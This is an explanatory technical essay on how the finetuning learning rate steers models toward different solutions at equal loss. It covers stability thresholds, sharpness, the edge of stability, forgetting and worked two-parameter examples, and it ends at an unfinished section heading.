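# Learning rate as implicit regularisation in finetuning: why large and small steps reach different models at the same loss

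## Finetuning, learning rates and models that tie on loss

Finetuning is the further training of a neural network that already works. A developer takes a large model, usually a language model (a program that predicts the next piece of a text), and trains it further on a smaller set of examples so that it learns, for example, to follow instructions or answer legal questions. The learning rate, or step size, sets how far each training step moves the model. Developers mostly tune it for speed and stability, since larger steps train the model faster but training doesn't converge if they are too large. The learning rate also affects which model comes out, so two runs that start from the same model, use the same data and fit those data equally well can produce different models if one takes larger steps. Most explanations of this draw on the theory of implicit regularisation, which grew out of attempts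 to understand why neural networks do well on data outside their training set.

### What a training step does

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together form a vector θ. Even a small language model today has about a billion. The loss L(θ) is a single number that measures how badly the model predicts the training data, and the gradient ∇L(θ) is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. Since the gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, gradient descent steps the opposite way:

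θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

The factor η is the learning rate. As the steps shrink towards zero and their number grows to match, the path becomes a smooth curve called gradient flow. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022), a short survey, notes that many theorems concern this limit because it is easier to analyse. Real training takes finite steps, and much of what follows depends on this difference.

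Computing the exact gradient takes a pass through the whole dataset. Minibatch stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes do with a small random batch B at each step:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L_B(θₜ)

This is far cheaper, but each step now carries some random error, and η multiplies the error along with the signal.

Most language-model training uses AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced. In the compact form that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives, the update is

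θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε) − ηλθₜ

Here m̂ₜ is a running average of recent gradients, v̂ₜ is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The last term, weight decay, pulls every parameter a little towards zero. Because of the division, a parameter whose gradients are steadily large and one whose gradients are steadily small both move by roughly η per step. AdamW's learning rate therefore sets roughly how far a parameter moves, while in plain gradient descent the learning rate multiplies the gradient. This means that a rate of 0.1 for gradient descent and a rate of 0.00001 for AdamW are not on the same scale.

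Because η also multiplies the weight decay term, a lower learning rate weakens the decay at each step. This could confound a comparison between learning rates, but finetuning experiments often use little or no weight decay. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets it to zero, and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) uses 10⁻⁷.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* pretrains a one-billion-parameter model at a learning rate that starts at 4 × 10⁻⁴ and barely falls, then finetunes it at rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. Watts and colleagues try twenty finetuning rates from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁴. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) settles on 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ for its seven-billion-parameter model.

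### Why many models have the same loss

If a model with two parameters predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has input (1, 1) and target 2, then any pair with w₁ + w₂ = 2 has zero loss. The pairs (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) therefore tie, but for the new input (1, 0) they predict 2, 1 and 0.

Cooper (2018) proved in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* that if a network with n parameters trains on d data points, with n larger than d, the set of parameters with zero loss is typically either empty or a smooth surface of n − d dimensions. Each data point imposes one equation on the parameters, which removes one dimension. Such a network is called overparameterised, and the training data can leave most of its solution undetermined.

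Language-model finetuning fits this picture only in part. The instruction-following version of Olmo Hybrid trained on 3.4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about half a token per parameter, but the reasoning version trained on 47.6 billion, nearly seven per parameter. Such runs also do not normally reach zero loss. However, models can tie on loss without a surplus of parameters. Fixing the loss at a value above its minimum imposes one equation on all n parameters, which leaves a surface of n − 1 dimensions, so it is unsurprising if two runs reach the same loss at different points. We still need to explain why the learning rate steers runs so consistently to particular parts of the surface.

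Regularisation is anything that selects one solution among those that fit. Explicit regularisation adds a term to the loss, such as (λ/2)‖θ‖², which penalises large parameters. In the two-parameter example, a small penalty of this kind selects (1, 1), since 1² + 1² is smaller than 2² + 0². Implicit regularisation is a preference that comes from the training algorithm rather than from a term in the loss. Gradient descent from (0, 0) also ends at (1, 1) without a penalty, because every gradient is a multiple of the input (1, 1), so the two parameters always change by the same amount. From (2, 0) it would not move, since the loss there is already zero. The solution therefore depends on where training starts as well as how it proceeds, and finetuning starts from a capable model.

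*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) makes implicit regularisation measurable by looking for a penalty R such that training on L + R gives the same result as the biased procedure gives on L alone. A formula for R is not always available. Vardi reports that for a single-neuron network with ReLU activation (which turns negative values into zero), trained on squared error, no non-trivial function of the parameters exactly captures the implicit bias of gradient flow.

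The idea of implicit regularisation took hold because explicit penalties seemed to do too little. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) argued that something other than network size must limit what networks learn. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) then reported that an image classifier with 1,649,402 parameters could memorise its training set of CIFAR-10 photographs, reaching 100% training accuracy with either true or random labels. Accuracy on new images was 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78%, which is guessing, after training on random ones. Weight decay raised the 85.75% only to 86.03%, so the explicit penalty explained little of the network's accuracy on new images.

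### Sharpness and the stability threshold

The step size can influence the outcome in one way that takes only school algebra to see. Consider a loss with a single parameter, L(x) = ½ax², where a is the curvature, or second derivative. Its slope is ax, so a step of gradient descent gives

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηaxₜ = (1 − ηa)xₜ

Every step multiplies the distance from the minimum by the same factor, 1 − ηa. The distance shrinks only if that factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive a means η < 2/a. With curvature 10, then, the learning rate must stay below 0.2. Starting from x = 1:

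| Learning rate | Factor 1 − 10η | x after one, two and three steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | settles smoothly |
| 0.15 | −0.5 | −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | settles, jumping from side to side |
| 0.20 | −1 | −1, 1, −1 | bounces for ever |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | −1.1, 1.21, −1.331 | diverges |

Equivalently, gradient descent with learning rate η can settle only where the curvature is below the stability threshold, 2/η.

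With many parameters, curvature differs by direction and is described by the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives. The calculation above applies separately along each of the Hessian's eigenvectors, with the eigenvalue in place of a. As the learning rate rises, the direction with the largest eigenvalue diverges first, so *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) defines sharpness as that eigenvalue. The paper gives an example with eigenvalues 20 and 1. A learning rate of 0.09 converges in both directions, but a rate of 0.11 diverges in the direction with eigenvalue 20, so the whole run diverges even though the other direction converges.

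A neural network's loss is not quadratic, and its curvature changes from place to place, so the threshold is a local test. At a zero-loss solution of the kind Cooper describes, the Hessian has n − d zero eigenvalues, for the directions along the surface of solutions. The other d eigenvalues are positive, and their size can vary across the surface. Training with a given step size may therefore be able to settle at one solution but not at another with the same loss.

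The 2/η threshold holds for gradient descent on the full dataset. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) shows that with minibatches, a run can become unstable while the sharpness of the full loss is still below 2/η, because stability depends on the curvature of the batch loss along the batch's gradient. For Adam, which AdamW modifies, *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) uses a Hessian rescaled by the optimiser's divisors, and the threshold becomes 38/η at the usual momentum setting of 0.9. An AdamW learning rate of 10⁻⁵ therefore doesn't imply that the model can remain stable at any sharpness up to 200,000.

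### Pretraining, supervised finetuning and forgetting

Language models learn in stages. In pretraining, a network starts from random parameters and learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text; the result is the base model. Supervised finetuning (SFT) continues from there with example inputs and outputs. The makers of Tülu 3, an openly documented set of finetuned models, describe in *Tulu 3* (2024) how they kept existing responses that people or leading models had written and generated new ones with GPT-4o where good responses were missing. For an input x and a desired output with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

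L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model with parameters θ gives to the right next token. A probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and certainty adds nothing.

This loss has no term for the base model's existing abilities, and finetuning can damage them. This damage is called forgetting. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, treat it as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data. Researchers often measure it by a general-capability score, the average accuracy on tasks unrelated to the finetuning data. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that finetuning cut these scores by an average of 33.2 percentage points in its experiments. After finetuning on nutrition, Qwen3-8B recognised 10.7% of questions that had nothing to do with food, down from 99.6%.

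### Comparing runs at equal loss

Suppose a researcher finetunes the same base model at a high and a low learning rate for the same number of steps, and the low-rate model forgets less. This shows very little, because the low-rate model may also have learned less. As Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) point out in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, a model trained at a learning rate of zero learns nothing and forgets nothing.

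The one-parameter loss with curvature 10 shows how unequal progress can make two runs look like different models. After ten steps from x = 1, a run with η = 0.05 is at 0.001, while a run with η = 0.001 is still at 0.90. This loss has only one minimum, and the slow run would get just as close to it after about 690 steps. The same difficulty arises in real finetuning. According to *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), lowering the rate under a standard schedule reduces forgetting, but the model then falls short on the new task.

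A matched-loss comparison compares runs at the point where their training loss on the finetuning data is equal, however many steps each run took. Marek and colleagues pretrained models with six million parameters on English, then finetuned them on Spanish until every run reached the same Spanish loss. At low learning rates, the rate multiplied by the number of steps was constant, as one would expect if the runs were all following the same gradient flow.

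Matching the training loss removes the most obvious alternative explanation, that one model is less trained. The slow run has still taken more steps, though, and the two models may differ in accuracy on fresh examples of the new task.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) compared finetuning runs at equal training loss and found that models trained with low learning rates kept more of the base model's general abilities than those trained with high ones. The runs had reached different solutions, rather than different stages on the way to the same one.

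### The puzzle

The finding conflicts with older research on training from scratch, where better solutions are usually attributed to large steps. Vardi cites experiments in which a larger step size, or a smaller batch, improved performance on new data, and the usual explanation is that large steps rule out sharp minima. Advice on finetuning instead favours small steps. In *Unveiling the Secret Recipe*, a practical guide to SFT, Pareja, Nayak and colleagues (2024) conjecture that low rates such as 2 × 10⁻⁵ help because they keep the model near its pretrained parameters. Some of the conflict arises because researchers test models trained from scratch on new examples of the training task, but test finetuned models on abilities they had before finetuning. This difference in testing does not explain how step size produces either effect.

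There are several candidate explanations, and they do not all exclude one another:

- On the stability account, a large step cannot settle where the loss is sharp, so it ends at a flatter solution.
- On the hidden-penalty account, finite steps and minibatch noise make training behave as if the loss contained an extra term, which changes what training minimises.
- On the feature-drift account, small steps leave the base model's internal features mostly in place (the lazy regime), whereas large steps rebuild them (the rich regime) and overwrite some of what pretraining put there.
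- The capacity account holds that a small model with very long pretraining has no room for new material, and so must lose old material at any step size.
- Another view blames the training objective, because SFT uses text that the model did not produce itself; Joshi and colleagues dispute this.
- Step count and the optimiser's own rescaling may account for part of what looks like an effect of the learning rate.
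- The base model's curvature may decide how large a step counts as large, which would also help to explain catastrophic overtraining, the finding that longer pretraining can leave a model worse after finetuning.

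## Three small problems in which the step size does or does not change the answer

Problems with two parameters are small enough to follow step by step, and they show when the learning rate changes the solution and when it doesn't. The calculations below use plain full-batch gradient descent, except where they use minibatches.

### Linear regression trained to zero loss

A model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on a single example with input (1, 2) and target 5. Every pair (w₁, w₂) with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits it exactly. The error is r = w₁ + 2w₂ − 5 and the loss is ½r². The gradient is r·(1, 2), so a step of gradient descent with step size η moves the parameters by −ηr·(1, 2). This multiplies the error by 1 − 5η, so training converges for any η between 0 and 0.4.

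All three runs start at (3, 0), where the error is −2. With η = 0.1 the parameters go to (3.2, 0.4), (3.3, 0.6), (3.35, 0.7) and so on, halving the error at each step. With η = 0.3 they overshoot at every step, going to (3.6, 1.2), (3.3, 0.6), (3.45, 0.9) and so on. With η = 0.2 they arrive in one step. All three runs converge to (3.4, 0.8), which is the exact fit closest to (3, 0).

As in the earlier two-parameter example, every step is a multiple of the input, so the step size sets only how far the parameters move along one line, which crosses the set of exact fits once. With more examples, each example's gradient is still a multiple of its own input, so the parameters always equal their starting values plus a linear combination of the inputs. Only one exact fit has this form, so every step size that converges reaches it. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit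 Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, give this argument for any loss that a single finite prediction minimises, including squared error. They add that minibatches don't change the result, since a minibatch gradient is also a combination of the inputs, and that momentum doesn't either if training starts from zero.

The result depends on the optimiser, however. AdaGrad, a forerunner of Adam, divides each parameter's gradient by the root of the sum of its past squares. In the example above, the second parameter's gradient is always twice the first's, and so is its divisor, so both parameters move by equal amounts. From (3, 0), AdaGrad therefore ends at (3.67, 0.67), a different exact fit. With one training example, that endpoint still doesn't depend on η. With several, the divisors depend on the path taken so far, and the path depends on η. For this reason, Gunasekar and colleagues don't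 expect that AdaGrad's endpoint on squared error can be described without the step size. AdamW divides in a similar way, so we can't assume that the step size is irrelevant in finetuning just because it is for plain gradient descent here.

The loss used in finetuning language models also differs from squared error because it approaches zero without ever reaching it. For linear classifiers with losses of this type, gradient descent drives the parameters to infinity. Gunasekar and colleagues cite a proof that, for almost all separable datasets, the direction of the parameters converges to the one that gives the widest margin between the classes, from any starting point and with any bounded step size. Like the earlier result, this one describes training that never ends, whereas real runs stop.

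### The same kind of problem, stopped early

Now suppose the loss has a single minimum, with curvature 1 in one direction and 0.1 in the other. Let a and b be the distances from the minimum in the sharp and flat directions, both starting at 1. The loss is then ½(a² + 0.1b²). As in the one-parameter case, each step multiplies a by 1 − η and b by 1 − 0.1η. The stability threshold is η = 2, above which training diverges.

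With η = 1.9, each step multiplies a by −0.9 and b by 0.81. After ten steps, a has size 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 and b is 0.81¹⁰ = 0.12. With η = 0.1, the factors are 0.9 and 0.99, and after fourteen steps a is 0.23 and b is 0.87. The losses are 0.062 and 0.064, close enough to count as tied in a matched-loss comparison, but the large-step run has covered 88% of the distance to the minimum along the flat direction and the small-step run only 13%.

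The next table gives several step sizes, with each run stopped the first time its loss falls below 0.065.

| η | Steps | Size of a (sharp) | Size of b (flat) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.064 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.041 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.057 |
| 1.8 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.061 |
| 1.9 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.062 |

Raising η tenfold, from 0.1 to 1.0, does not change the result in the flat direction. The result changes only as η nears 2, where the sharp direction bounces from side to side and shrinks slowly, which keeps the loss high long enough for the flat direction to converge. *On the Benefits of Large Learning Rates for Kernel Methods* (Beugnot, Mairal and Rudi, 2022) accordingly defines a large step as one between 2/(σ₁ + σₙ) and 2/σ₁, where σ₁ and σₙ are the largest and smallest curvatures. Here that range is 1.82 to 2. When the largest curvature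 is a thousand times the smallest, the range covers only the top 0.1% of stable step sizes.

Below that range, taking more steps largely compensates for a smaller step size. With η = 0.01 the loss takes 146 steps to reach 0.064, and the run stops at (0.23, 0.86), almost exactly where η = 0.1 stopped. Marek and colleagues saw the same pattern at low finetuning rates. The product of step size and step count acts much like the inverse of an explicit penalty's strength. *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (2026) studies a linear model that learns T tasks one after another with N steps on each, and finds that the best fixed step size is of order ln T/(NT). With that step size, early stopping matches a well-tuned L2 penalty up to a factor that approaches 1 as the number of tasks grows. If the starting point is already the average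 of the tasks' true solutions, the best step size is zero.

Whether the large-step or the small-step model is better depends on what the test measures. If the test loss weights both directions equally, it is 0.07 for the large-step model and 0.40 for the small-step model. At exactly equal training loss, the large-step model has the lower test loss when the test gives the flat direction more relative weight than training did, and the higher test loss when the test gives that direction less. The small-step model is closer to the start, at a distance of 0.78 compared with 1.09 for the large-step model. A researcher who cares about new examples of the task could therefore prefer the large-step model, while one who cares about preserving the initial model could prefer the small-step model.

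The two-direction picture comes from *Learning Rate Annealing Can Provably Help Generalization, Even for Convex Problems* (Nakkiran, 2020), which gives an example where the mismatch between training and test loss arises by chance. Inputs are either (1, 0) or (0, 1), equally often, and the training set has three examples. With probability 3/4 it contains two of one kind and one of the other. If β₁ is the error in the parameter for the more common input and β₂ the error in the other, the training loss is then ⅔β₁² + ⅓β₂², while the test loss is ½β₁² + ½β₂². A training loss of ε corresponds to a test loss of 0.75ε if it comes entirely from β₁, and 1.5ε if it comes entirely from β₂.

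Gradient flow reduces β₁ twice as fast as β₂, so it tends to stop near the second, worse case. Nakkiran's alternative takes K steps at a large rate and then switches to gradient flow. In the proof the large rate is 3/2, the stability threshold of this loss, so β₁ flips sign at every step without shrinking. The factor for β₂ is 1 − ⅔ × 3/2 = 0, so a single step removes that error. Gradient flow then reduces β₁ until the training loss is ε, and the test loss is half that of gradient flow alone.

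The loss here is convex and has a unique minimum, so the result requires only early stopping, not the complicated landscape of a neural network. Nakkiran presents it as a toy example and notes that real networks have many basins instead of one.

Beugnot and colleagues extend the idea to kernel methods, which are linear models on a fixed, often very large, set of transformed features. Their theorem uses κ, the ratio of a loss's largest curvature to its smallest. They prove that, at comparable training loss, the large-step model's excess test error is at most 34 × κ(test)/κ(train) times the small-step model's. This guarantees an advantage only if κ(train) is more than 34 times κ(test). In experiments on 1,000 handwritten digits, the advantage appeared close to the threshold but vanished as training continued, as expected when both runs approach the same minimum.

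These results would matter little in practice if they required step sizes so near the limit. In *Direction Matters*, Wu, Braverman and colleagues (2020) raise this objection against Nakkiran, because in their model the step size that full-batch gradient descent needs grows with the number of training examples. They argue that minibatches reduce the step size needed, because the loss on a single example can be much more sharply curved than the average loss.

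Their illustration has two training examples, and its full loss has curvatures 4 and 1. The first example alone has curvature 8 in the sharp direction, so a step of 0.275 is above that example's stability threshold of 2/8 = 0.25 but well below the full loss's threshold of 0.5. The errors in the sharp and flat directions both start at 0.6. Full-batch descent multiplies them by −0.1 and 0.725 per step, so after two steps they have sizes 0.006 and 0.315, with a loss of 0.050. SGD, taking one example at a time, multiplies them by −1.2 and 0.45 per pass through the data, so after five passes the sharp error has grown to 1.49 and the flat one has shrunk to 0.011. If the rate then drops to 0.025, ten more passes bring them to 0.16 and 0.007, with a loss of 0.051. The training losses are nearly equal, but almost all of the remaining error is in the flat direction for full-batch descent and in the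 sharp direction for SGD. On a test that weights the directions equally, the SGD solution has about a quarter of the squared error.

Wu and colleagues prove a general version for linear regression with far more parameters than examples. SGD that starts with a moderate learning rate and then lowers it comes close to the lowest test error possible at a given training loss, but full-batch gradient descent and SGD with a small rate throughout do not. They also trained a five-layer network on 2,000 images of clothing from FashionMNIST, and SGD with the moderate initial rate was the most accurate on new images. The theory doesn't cover that network, so the experiment shows only that the pattern can extend beyond linear models.

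In linear regression, noise therefore does not change the endpoint if training runs to an exact fit, but it can change which errors remain if training stops earlier.

### A model that multiplies its parameters

Early stopping is not necessary once the model is nonlinear in its parameters. The simplest case is a network with one weight in each of two layers, which predicts uv·x. With input 1 and target 1 the loss is

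L(u, v) = ½(uv − 1)²

and every point on the curve uv = 1 has zero loss. Write r = uv − 1 for the error. The gradient is (rv, ru), and the second derivatives are v² for u, u² for v, and 2uv − 1 for the mixed term. At a minimum the mixed term is 1, so the Hessian's determinant is u²v² − 1 = 0. One eigenvalue must be zero, and the other equals the sum of the diagonal. This makes the sharpness u² + v², as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity*, also derive for vectors. It is lowest, at 2, where u = v = 1, and it rises without limit as the two weights become unequal.

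In linear regression the sharpness was the same at every exact fit, whereas here it varies along the curve.

The quantity Q = u² − v² measures how unbalanced the weights are. Under gradient flow, u changes at rate −rv and v at rate −ru, so Q changes at rate −2ruv + 2ruv = 0. Gradient flow therefore stays on the curve of constant Q where it started. *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues, 2022) uses the same proof for a wider family of losses.

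A finite step doesn't conserve Q. The new weights are u − ηrv and v − ηru. On squaring and subtracting, the terms in η cancel and the terms in η² remain:

Q(new) = Q × (1 − η²r²)

*Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) applies this identity to general losses of the product uv. By this identity, when ηr is small, Q hardly changes and training ends where gradient flow would. When ηr is large, training crosses to another part of the solution curve.

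Start at (4, 0.3), where uv is 1.2, the error is 0.2 and Q is 15.91. The point with uv = 1 and the same Q is (4.00, 0.25), which has sharpness 16.04. Its stability threshold on the learning rate is 2/16.04, or about 0.125. With η = 0.01 training ends at that point. With η = 0.2 it can't, because the stability threshold is then 10:

| Step | u | v | uv | Loss | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.02 | 15.91 |
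| 1 | 3.99 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 15.88 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.49 | 1.97 | 0.47 | 15.76 |
| 3 | 3.90 | −0.28 | −1.11 | 2.22 | 15.17 |
| 4 | 3.79 | 1.36 | 5.15 | 8.63 | 12.48 |
| 5 | 2.65 | −1.78 | −4.73 | 16.44 | 3.86 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 1.26 | 0.77 | 0.03 | −1.22 |
| End | 0.75 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0 | −1.22 |

The error roughly doubles at each of the first few steps and changes sign each time. Q barely moves until the error is large, then drops sharply within three steps. The loss rises more than 800-fold before it falls, a pattern often called the catapult. The final sharpness is 2.3, far below the limit of 10.

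No step below about 0.125 does this. Multiplying out the new weights shows that each step multiplies the error by 1 − η(u² + v²) + η²r·uv. Near the start u² + v² is about 16 and the last term is tiny, so for η below 0.125 the factor lies between −1 and 1 apart from small corrections, and the error never grows much beyond its initial 0.2. Each step then removes less than 0.07% of Q. Close to the threshold these losses add up, because the error dies away slowly, but even there training ends at about (3.96, 0.25). The endpoint is nearly independent of the step size up to the threshold and then changes quickly:

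| η | Highest loss | End point | Sharpness there | Limit 2/η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | (4.00, 0.25) | 16.0 | 200 |
| 0.12 | 0.02 | (3.99, 0.25) | 16.0 | 16.7 |
| 0.15 | 2.5 | (3.11, 0.32) | 9.8 | 13.3 |
| 0.20 | 16.4 | (0.75, 1.33) | 2.3 | 10 |

Larger steps give flatter solutions only up to a point. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, derive the exact largest step size that converges for this loss, which is 0.249 when starting from (4, 0.3). Near that value, starts that are arbitrarily close together can end at minima of very different sharpness, so large steps no longer simply favour flat minima. Wang and colleagues prove that the final sharpness stays below 2/η, but for this start their proof only covers step sizes up to 0.199. For some other losses, including binary cross-entropy, Gan proves that a run that begins slightly above the threshold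 ends just under 2/η rather than far below it, which is closer to the edge of stability seen in real networks. Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*, study products of more than two weights and show that, for many starts and step sizes, no step increases the sharpness of the solution that gradient flow would reach from the current point.

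All the end points in the table make the same prediction, since uv = 1 at each of them. The step size has changed the parameters but not the function, so this problem on its own can't explain why two finetuned models behave differently. Suppose the same network has another output, equal to u, that is absent from the finetuning data. This output starts at 4. It is still 4.00 after training with η = 0.01, but it falls to 0.75 after training with η = 0.2. Both runs fit the new data perfectly, but the run with the larger step has lost the old ability.

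In a less contrived model, Ahn and colleagues find that step size changes the predictions directly. They train a small ReLU network to detect a signal hidden in noise, which requires a negative bias so that weak inputs produce no output. In a simplified version of the training dynamics with input dimension d, they prove that the bias stays near zero for step sizes below 8π/d² and becomes clearly negative for larger ones. In their experiment with d = 200, the threshold is about 0.0006, and test accuracy rises with step size. However, they compared runs at equal values of η times the number of steps, not at equal loss.

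### Which conditions finetuning meets

The step size made no difference only when plain gradient descent trained a linear model to an exact fit. Finetuning a language model meets none of these conditions, because training stops above the minimum and uses minibatches and AdamW, and the network multiplies its parameters together across many layers. Even if small steps keep the network so close to its base model that it behaves almost linearly, the learning rate can still affect the result through early stopping, minibatch noise and the optimiser.

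A larger η also amplifies minibatch error, but this noise alone does not seem to explain the benefits of a large learning rate. In *Special Properties of Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, Mohtashami, Jaggi and Stich (2022) increased the noise in neural-network training while holding the learning rate fixed, and the extra noise did not reproduce those benefits. They also construct functions on which full-batch descent with a large step almost surely escapes a sharp local minimum and reaches the global one, while descent with a small step sometimes stays trapped.

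In the product problem, the threshold of 0.125 came from the curvature near the starting point, so a step of 0.15 is large from (4, 0.3) but would be small from (1.2, 1). Something similar seems to hold for language models. Rofin and colleagues found that, at a fixed learning rate, the internal features of sharper pretrained checkpoints changed more during finetuning.

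## The stability account: large steps can settle only where the loss is flat

In the product example, gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 could not settle at the sharp minimum that a step size of 0.01 reached. The stability account extends this to whole networks. Many solutions fit the training data, but a run with large steps cannot settle at the sharpest of them, so the learning rate limits where training can end. The account is attractive because it does not depend on minibatch noise, early stopping or a special starting point.

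### Minima that repel large steps

Close to a minimum the loss is nearly quadratic, so if the sharpness there is above the threshold, the run moves away from the minimum as in the one-parameter example. If the sharpness is 10% above the threshold, each step multiplies the displacement along the sharpest direction by −1.2. A run displaced by 0.001 in that direction is about 1.5 away after forty steps, if the loss stays quadratic over that distance.

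Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, call a minimum linearly stable if SGD that starts within a small distance of it stays, on average, within that distance in the long run. They prove that a linearly stable minimum has a sharpness of at most 2/η at any batch size, because the average of SGD's possible steps is the full-batch step. For full-batch gradient descent, the condition is also sufficient. With minibatches, a minimum that meets it can still be unstable, so the limit on sharpness can be lower than 2/η.

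They also show this filter in a small ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer. Two runs differ only in step size. They start from the same parameters and use the same step size until they are close to a minimum, and then one of them triples its step size. Its loss jumps, and it settles at a different minimum, where the network computes a smoother function of the input. Both runs fit the training points.

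### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues found that small steps don't necessarily lead to flat minima, so the filter can matter. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full-batch gradient descent with a step size of 1/300, until it classified 99% of the images correctly. Apart from a brief dip at the start, the sharpness rose throughout, which they call progressive sharpening, though it never reached the threshold of 600. In VGG, a standard image network, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 along a close numerical approximation of gradient flow. Keeping the sharpness below the threshold throughout would require a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 training steps. With a step size of 0.16, training took 329 steps.

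With larger steps, the rising sharpness reaches the threshold. When Cohen and colleagues trained the small network with η = 0.01, the sharpness reached 200 and the parameters began to oscillate along the sharpest direction. The oscillations grew, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped, but the run didn't diverge. For the rest of training, the sharpness hovered at or just above 200, while the loss rose and fell from step to step but declined over longer periods. This pattern, called the edge of stability, also appeared in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks, each with two loss functions, and in a Transformer trained on text.

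In one of their experiments, they trained at the edge with η = 2/200, then cut the step size to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness started to rise at once and stopped only when the run reached its new edge, so the larger step had been holding it down. Finetuning is similar in one respect, since it usually uses a lower learning rate than pretraining.

The account also predicts that the learning rate affects only a run's speed if the sharpness along the gradient-flow path never exceeds 2/η, because the run can then follow that path to the end. In many of the networks, runs with different step sizes followed the same path until each reached its own threshold, but the Transformer and a deep linear network strayed from gradient flow earlier. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 with batches of 4,096, ten optimisers that differ in how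 they use momentum, and learning rates from 10⁻⁷ upwards. At low rates the loss and sharpness curves almost coincided once they had corrected for momentum and plotted the curves against learning rate times steps. At high rates the sharpness was inversely proportional to the learning rate. Two finetuning runs whose sharpness stays below the threshold should therefore end at nearly the same model when their losses match, apart from the effects of noise, and Marek and colleagues' low-rate runs are consistent with this.

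Sharpening has exceptions, some of them relevant to language models. Cohen and colleagues saw less of it in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, the loss SFT uses, sharpness usually fell at the end of training, because this loss becomes flat once the network confidently predicts the right answers. Lee and Lee found that at some learning rates sharpness never rose above its starting value. There is still no full explanation of why networks sharpen.

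### How the swings push the sharpness down

On a quadratic loss, a run above the threshold diverges. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why a neural network's run doesn't. Let u be the sharpest direction, S the sharpness and x the displacement along u. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

∇L(θ + xu) ≈ ∇L(θ) + xS·u + ½x²∇S

The middle term changes sign with x at every step, so it roughly cancels over two steps. The last term depends on x², so it points along ∇S on both sides of the valley. Gradient descent moves against it, which lowers the sharpness. A quadratic approximation misses this term because it treats the curvature as constant.

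Write y for the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Let α = −∇L·∇S, which measures how fast ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β = ‖∇S‖², which measures how strongly the swings lower it. The two quantities then evolve as

xₜ₊₁ = −(1 + ηyₜ)xₜ

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η(α − βxₜ²/2)

To see a full cycle, take η = 0.01, α = 100 and β = 200, which are convenient rather than realistic values. The threshold is 200, and each step changes the sharpness by 1 − x². Starting from x = 0.1 at a sharpness of 200:

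| Step | Size of x | Sharpness | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 200.0 | run reaches the threshold |
| 10 | 0.15 | 209.9 | sharpness climbs, swings still small |
| 20 | 0.58 | 219.0 | swings grow quickly |
| 24 | 1.19 | 220.5 | sharpness peaks |
| 28 | 2.40 | 213.9 | swings push sharpness down |
| 31 | 3.06 | 194.8 | sharpness below threshold, swings at their largest |
| 37 | 0.72 | 169.6 | swings die away, sharpness at its lowest |
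| 40 | 0.25 | 171.7 | sharpness climbs again |

The sharpness starts to fall when x exceeds √(2α/β), which is 1 here. In Damian and colleagues' experiments, the cycles eventually became steady swings of about this size, with the sharpness close to 2/η.

The mechanism depends on the curvature changing as the weights change. In linear regression the curvature is constant, so ∇S and β are both zero, nothing restrains the swings, and the run diverges. A finetuning run that stays so close to its base model that the network behaves linearly would also have little of this protection.

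### The path that large steps follow

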